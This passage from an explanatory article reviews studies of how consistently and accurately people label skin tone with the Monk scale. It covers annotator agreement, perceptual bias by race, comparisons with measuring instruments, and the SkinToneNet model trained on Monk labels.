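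Collecting extra ratings only where annotators disagree can save money. Groh and colleagues describe such a procedure at Centaur Labs, a data-labelling company. The procedure stopped collecting ratings for an image once one answer was three ratings ahead of every other, and otherwise took the majority answer after 20 ratings. For skin tone, a rule like this could stop too early if the first few annotators all came from the same region.

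As another option, Schumann and colleagues propose having a large and varied group of annotators each label only some of the images, then using a machine learning model to predict the missing ratings. If an annotator usually chose half a tone lighter than the others, for example, the model could learn that from the images they had in common. Nobody had tried this for skin tone when Schumann and colleagues wrote, but researchers have tested similar methods on language data and on judgements of how alike faces look. A model trained mostly on light-skinned faces might predict ratings of dark skin badly. The released MST-E ratings are little help for testing the idea, because they don't identify the annotators.

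### Who can set the right answer?

Schumann and colleagues first submitted their paper to the 2023 FAccT conference, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, but the reviewers rejected it. According to the researchers' summary, the reviewers found the work relevant but objected to its use of an unnamed "Monk Skin Tone scale expert" as the standard against which annotators were compared. They asked what qualified this person to establish the truth about a trait that the researchers themselves call subjective.

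The researchers replied that they had left out the name to keep the review anonymous. In the new version, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, they name Monk as the expert and cite his research on skin tone and his role as the scale's creator.

This answers the question about credentials, but not the more basic one. If people in different places legitimately see skin tone differently, expertise in colourism doesn't make one person's view correct for everyone. The researchers call Monk's labels "ground truth" in one version of the text and "oracle" or "intended" annotations in another. "Intended" is the best term, because Monk can reasonably decide what he meant by MST6. Agreement with him then shows that annotators use the scale as he intends, which matters if different teams are to use it in the same way. It is weaker evidence that they would have reached his answers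 by themselves, since their training may have included his labels.

Groh and colleagues instead measured how much three dermatologists disagreed with each other, since they did not want to treat any one person as the authority on a subjective task. They then checked whether crowd workers disagreed with the dermatologists more than the dermatologists disagreed among themselves, and found that for most images they did not. But on a sample of images where two crowds had differed by more than one point, some comparisons showed significantly lower agreement between crowd and dermatologists.

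With only one expert, Schumann and colleagues could not measure how closely experts agree with each other. Two experts might also differ by an average of 0.78, or they might be much closer. Monk's own consistency is unknown too, because the researchers do not report asking him to label the pictures a second time. If he changed his answer by a tone for half of the 19 people, much of the gap between him and the annotators could be his own variation, but if he gave the same answers every time, the gap would be a real difference in how he and the annotators use the scale. He could settle this by relabelling the 19 Golden images a few months later, in random order and without seeing his earlier answers.

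## What later studies found

When Google released MST-E, hardly anyone outside the company had tested the Monk scale. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) were among the first to try, in *Skin Deep*. They recruited 165 annotators in the United States, mostly through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and varied the labelling task to see whether the answers changed.

Each annotator labelled six pictures, either portraits or medical photographs of skin disease. They used either the ten Monk colours or six Fitzpatrick colours, arranged from light to dark or from dark to light, which made eight versions of the task. Annotators marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous line above the colours instead of picking one tone. A wide gap between the two marks meant the annotator was unsure, and annotators disagreed when they put their marks in different places.

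Annotators agreed more on the portraits than on the medical photographs (p = 0.0015 for the lower marks and 0.0029 for the upper ones). They were also surer of their answers when the colours ran from dark to light (p = 0.029), except when they used the Fitzpatrick colours on medical photographs. Agreement didn't differ significantly between the Monk and Fitzpatrick colours, but this is a weak test of ten tones against six, because annotators marked a continuous line and could answer between the colours on either scale. The annotators' own skin tone made no significant difference either, but the study had little chance of finding one because 78% of them were White.

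The portraits and the medical photographs came from different collections, so the face may not be why annotators agreed more on the portraits. If it was, it could have helped in two ways. A face shows more skin and gives clues about the lighting, which should make labels more accurate. It also lets annotators guess the person's race, and annotators who rely on race in the same way will agree more without seeing the skin any more accurately. Barrett and colleagues raise this second possibility but couldn't test it. Their review of 50 computer-vision papers gives some reason for concern, because four used racial terms as their skin tone categories.

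### Equal skin, different labels

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know the skin's actual colour. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) had measured it with a colorimeter, a handheld instrument that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. They chose eight people, four Black and four White, with lighter and darker skin in both groups. Three cameras had photographed each person on the same day.

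The researchers then showed the faces on tablets to 1,523 raters. Each rater saw one picture of each person. Of the raters, 760 used the Monk scale, and the others used the Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale, a new ten-tone scale that Cook's team had built from its own measurements.

Raters on the Monk scale were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81, 0.87 or 0.89 depending on the camera. But after statistical adjustment for measured skin colour, their ratings were still 2.1 tones lighter on average for White subjects than for Black subjects. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The lightness of the faces in the pictures didn't differ in the same way, so the cameras can't explain the gap. The psychologists Levin and Banaji had already found that perceived race affects how light people think a face is, even in greyscale.

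In the model, one Monk tone corresponds to about 8.5 units of measured lightness, so the gap is nearly 18 units. That is almost half the range among volunteers in a companion study, whose skin measured from about 30 to 70.

Raters can easily agree closely while sharing a large bias. If two people have identical skin and every rater puts one at MST4 and the other at MST6, agreement is perfect, and the ICC counts the two-tone gap as a real difference between them. A shared bias can even raise the ICC. Suppose a group's skin tones have a variance of 4 and ratings of the same person have a variance of 0.92, which gives an ICC of 0.81. If every rater then sees half the group as one tone darker than they are and the other half as one tone lighter, regardless of their actual skin, the variance between people rises to 5 and the ICC rises to 0.84, even though the labels are less accurate.

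This is a problem for the advice to mix annotators from several regions. Mixing can balance out biases that differ between regions, but not a bias they all share. Cook and colleagues make this point against Schumann and colleagues. In their study, about 250 raters of different races judged each picture on each scale, and the gap remained. Black raters chose tones about 0.3 lighter than White raters did, and a mixed group would average out that difference but leave the 2.1-tone gap almost unchanged. However, the study grouped its raters by US census categories and did not compare countries. Annotators in Ghana or Brazil might rely on race less, or in a different way.

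The main weakness is that the researchers estimated the effects of lightness, hue, colour strength, race and gender from only eight people. The model's 95% interval for the gap, 1.8 to 2.3 tones, is narrow because the study had hundreds of raters. Anything else that set the four Black subjects apart, such as the colour of their lips, could account for part of the gap. The most direct comparison, between a Black and a White person with similar measured lightness, uses only two pairs.

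Other objections matter less. Nobody calibrated the tablets, but each rater judged all eight faces on the same kind of screen, and a bright screen wouldn't lighten only the White subjects. The raters saw flat colour patches instead of the shaded spheres that Google recommends for annotation, and they had no training in the scale. Either could change the size of the gap, so the study is worth repeating with trained annotators and spheres.

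Cook's team was also promoting a rival scale, the CST. Its colours come from 2,517 colorimeter readings and are evenly spaced in lightness, so it is unsurprising that they matched a colorimeter better than Monk's did. But the race gap on the CST scale was 2.2 tones, about the same as on Monk's. The team argues that the bias is smaller when measured in lightness, because the CST steps are smaller. The title of the 2025 journal version no longer mentions reduced perceptual bias.

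Raters in the study coped better with differences in lighting. The same faces differed by about 23 units of lightness between two of the cameras. If raters had simply matched the colours on the screen, their ratings would have shifted by about 2.7 tones, but they shifted by only 0.6. This supports the claim by Schumann and colleagues that people can allow for the conditions in which a photograph was taken, and it suggests that they can do much of this without training.

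In the companion study, 1,747 people rated their own skin. Showing the Monk scale on a white background instead of a grey one made their answers 0.7 tones lighter. Answers also differed by about 0.4 tones between the two test sites, after adjustment for measured skin colour and race. Shifts of this size from the setting alone could explain part of Google's regional differences.

### Does a social scale have to match an instrument?

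Monk could reply that his scale is meant to record skin tone as other people perceive it, not to measure it as a colorimeter does. If most people see a Black man as darker than a White man whose skin reflects the same light, a darker label accurately records how people see him. It may also predict discrimination better than a measurement would. For a sociologist who studies colourism, the two-tone gap is a finding, and correcting it would lose information.

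That is a good defence for social research, but it doesn't cover every use of the labels. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can give wrong readings because of the pigment in the skin, however onlookers perceive the patient's skin tone. The defence is also only partly convincing for face software. Google's researchers chose models of mixed ethnicity for MST-E so that annotators would learn to judge tone separately from race. If race shifts a label by two tones, an audit by skin tone also partly measures differences by race, and a developer who finds a gap in error rates can't tell whether dark pixels or facial features caused it.

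### Hospital studies

Medical researchers have since tested the scale on patients, often because of concerns about oximeters or software that detects skin cancer. Cu, Dundas and colleagues cropped the forehead and both cheeks from photographs of 90 surgical patients (*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications*, 2025). Three annotators each labelled every crop three times on the Monk scale, giving 810 labels per annotator. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, Weir, Li and colleagues had two raters judge the skin tone of 64 patients in person, at up to 24 places on each patient's body (*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, 2025). Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues compared a trained investigator's label with the participant's own for 517 adults (*Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a conference poster from Rotterdam).

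| Study | Whose Monk ratings | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues | Annotators within a region, Golden and Challenging images | ICC, one rating | 0.82–0.96 |
| Cook and colleagues | 760 raters, faces | ICC, one rating | 0.81–0.89 |
| Cu and colleagues | Three annotators, cropped skin | ICC, average of three | 0.64 |
| Weir and colleagues | Two raters, in person | Weighted kappa, linear | 0.75 |
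| Diamantidis and colleagues | Investigator and participant | Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.91 |

These figures are on different scales. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The linear version counts a two-tone disagreement twice as heavily as a one-tone disagreement, and the quadratic version counts it four times as heavily. Suppose two raters differ by exactly one tone on every face, in a set spread evenly over the ten tones. Chance would produce an average difference of 3.3 tones and an average squared difference of 16.5, so the linear kappa is 1 − 1/3.3, or 0.70, and the quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/16.5, or 0.94. The same ratings give both values, even though the raters never chose the same tone. Rotterdam's 0.91 may therefore reflect no better agreement than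 New York's 0.75.

The ICC of 0.64 from Cu's team describes the average of three annotators' ratings. For a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula, run backwards, gives 0.64 / (3 − 2 × 0.64), or about 0.37. One reason for the low agreement is that most of the patients had fairly light skin, and a narrow range of tones lowers the ICC. The annotators also saw only a patch of skin, while Google's saw the whole photograph. Barrett's finding about portraits suggests that this difference matters.

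But much of the disagreement seems to come from one annotator. The first two had a weighted kappa of 0.64 with each other, and only 0.36 and 0.30 with the third. All three were consistent with their own earlier answers, and they ranked the patients similarly from light to dark (0.85 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings). So the third annotator probably used the scale differently, for instance by choosing darker tones for everybody. With only three annotators, one such habit can dominate the result, which is a good reason to use more. The 95% interval for the ICC runs from 0.02 to 0.85.

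Cu and colleagues also found that patients placed themselves nearer the ends of the scale than the annotators did. They subtracted each patient's own rating from the annotators' rating and report a correlation of −0.84 between this difference and the patient's own rating. Part of this correlation arises because the patient's rating is in both quantities. Two unrelated sets of ratings with equal spread would give about −0.71. The patients also had no mirror, so they may have been judging their hands or arms.

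The New York study comes closest so far to testing whether too many colours reduce agreement. Its two raters also used a Pantone guide with 138 skin colours, and their kappa was 0.45 for its 15 levels of pigment and 0.37 for undertone, well below the 0.75 on the Monk scale. This is consistent with the case for a short scale, but it doesn't show that the scale should have exactly ten tones. One rater also judged the same skin again at least four weeks later from photographs taken in white light, and the labels were on average 0.7 tones lighter than in person.

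### How well do the tones match measured colour?

Weir and colleagues and Diamantidis and colleagues both compared the labels with instrument readings. In both studies, the Monk scale matched measured colour better than the Fitzpatrick scale did, but still only loosely. In New York, the researchers checked whether each colour reading was closer to others with the same label than to those with a different one. Their index, which is 1 for cleanly separated groups, was near 0. In Rotterdam, the researchers sorted people into MST1–4, MST5–7 and MST8–10, the groups that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed for testing oximeters. In measured pigmentation, 67% of the middle group overlapped with the light group and 63% with the dark group. Merging the ten tones into three groups makes it easier for annotators to agree, but it doesn't make the groups physically distinct.

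Monk also worked on a larger comparison, which appeared as a preprint in February 2025. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues studied 789 people and found that the share with "dark" skin depended heavily on the method. A manufacturer could therefore make a group of test subjects look more diverse by choosing a different scale. The share was 26% by a visual Fitzpatrick scale, 16% by the Monk scale, and 14% by a spectrophotometer with the usual cut-off, or 7% with a stricter one.

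In the same preprint's measurements of the Monk colours, neighbouring tones are 11.3 units of colour distance apart on average, but MST1 and MST2 are only 3.0 apart, and MST9 and MST10 are 6.8 apart. A one-tone error is therefore a much smaller colour difference at the light end of the scale than in the middle. When people came back on another day, their Monk rating typically varied by one tone. Some of that may be real change in their skin, because visits were about 100 days apart on average and the instrument readings also varied.

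Measuring devices can also disagree with each other. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, one of them the model used in New York. Each device gave nearly the same reading twice, with an ICC of 0.97 or higher. But the two devices' individual typology angles were 36 degrees apart on average, enough to move a person by a category or more. One participant reported very light skin but measured as dark on one of the devices. Lipnick and colleagues compared a different pair of devices and found that the two sets of readings had indistinguishable distributions. Studies that report measured skin tone therefore need to name the instrument, especially when they use a fixed cut-off.

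### A model trained on Monk labels

MST-E's terms forbid training models on its photographs, and two larger collections with Monk labels, FACET and Casual Conversations v2, have similar bans. Matias and colleagues cite such bans as a reason for making Skin Tone in the Wild, a set of 42,313 images of 3,564 people that is open for training. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, from the New York study, is also free to reuse with credit, but its 4,879 images are close-ups of skin rather than portraits.

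Matias's team labelled faces from existing public collections, using MST-E as a guide. Beside each new face, the annotators saw MST-E's Golden images and pictures of the same people in poor light or with their faces partly covered. A ten-page protocol told annotators not to infer skin tone from race or lighting, a sensible precaution given Cook's findings. The annotators agreed within one tone 88% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the protocol worked, because annotators who all relied on race would agree just as well. Only one annotator labelled the whole set, so a model trained on it mostly learns that person's judgments.

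The model, SkinToneNet, predicts a Monk tone from the whole picture. The researchers tested it on people it had not seen in training:

| Test images | Exact tone | Within one tone |
|---|---|---|
| Skin Tone in the Wild | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E, all images | 40% | 86% |
| MST-E, Golden images | 64% | 100% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |

On MST-E, an existing program that uses the skin colour in the pixels got within one tone for only 45% of images, compared with 28% for random guessing. Software can therefore do far better than the nearest-colour method that Schumann and colleagues rejected. The 100% score is less impressive than it sounds, because MST-E has only 19 Golden images. MST-E is also not a fully independent test, because the annotators could see its pictures while they labelled the training data, so Monk's way of using the scale had already influenced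 the model's training. The lower scores on the other two collections may reflect harder photographs, or annotators who used the ten tones differently.

Matias and colleagues also found that testing a model on people in its training data inflates its accuracy. When the training and test data shared people, SkinToneNet chose the exact tone 91% of the time, averaged over the ten tones. That version was right only 36% of the time on new people, because it had largely learned to recognise individuals. MST-E has about 80 pictures of each person, so a developer who split the pictures at random would have the same problem even if the terms allowed training.

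Many of the people at MST7 to MST10 in the new data came from one collection, CASIA-Face-Africa, so a model could learn to recognize that collection's photographs instead of skin tone. SkinToneNet's good results on MST-E suggest that it doesn't rely mainly on this shortcut. The researchers also ran the model on popular face collections, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found few people from MST6 to MST10 in any of them.
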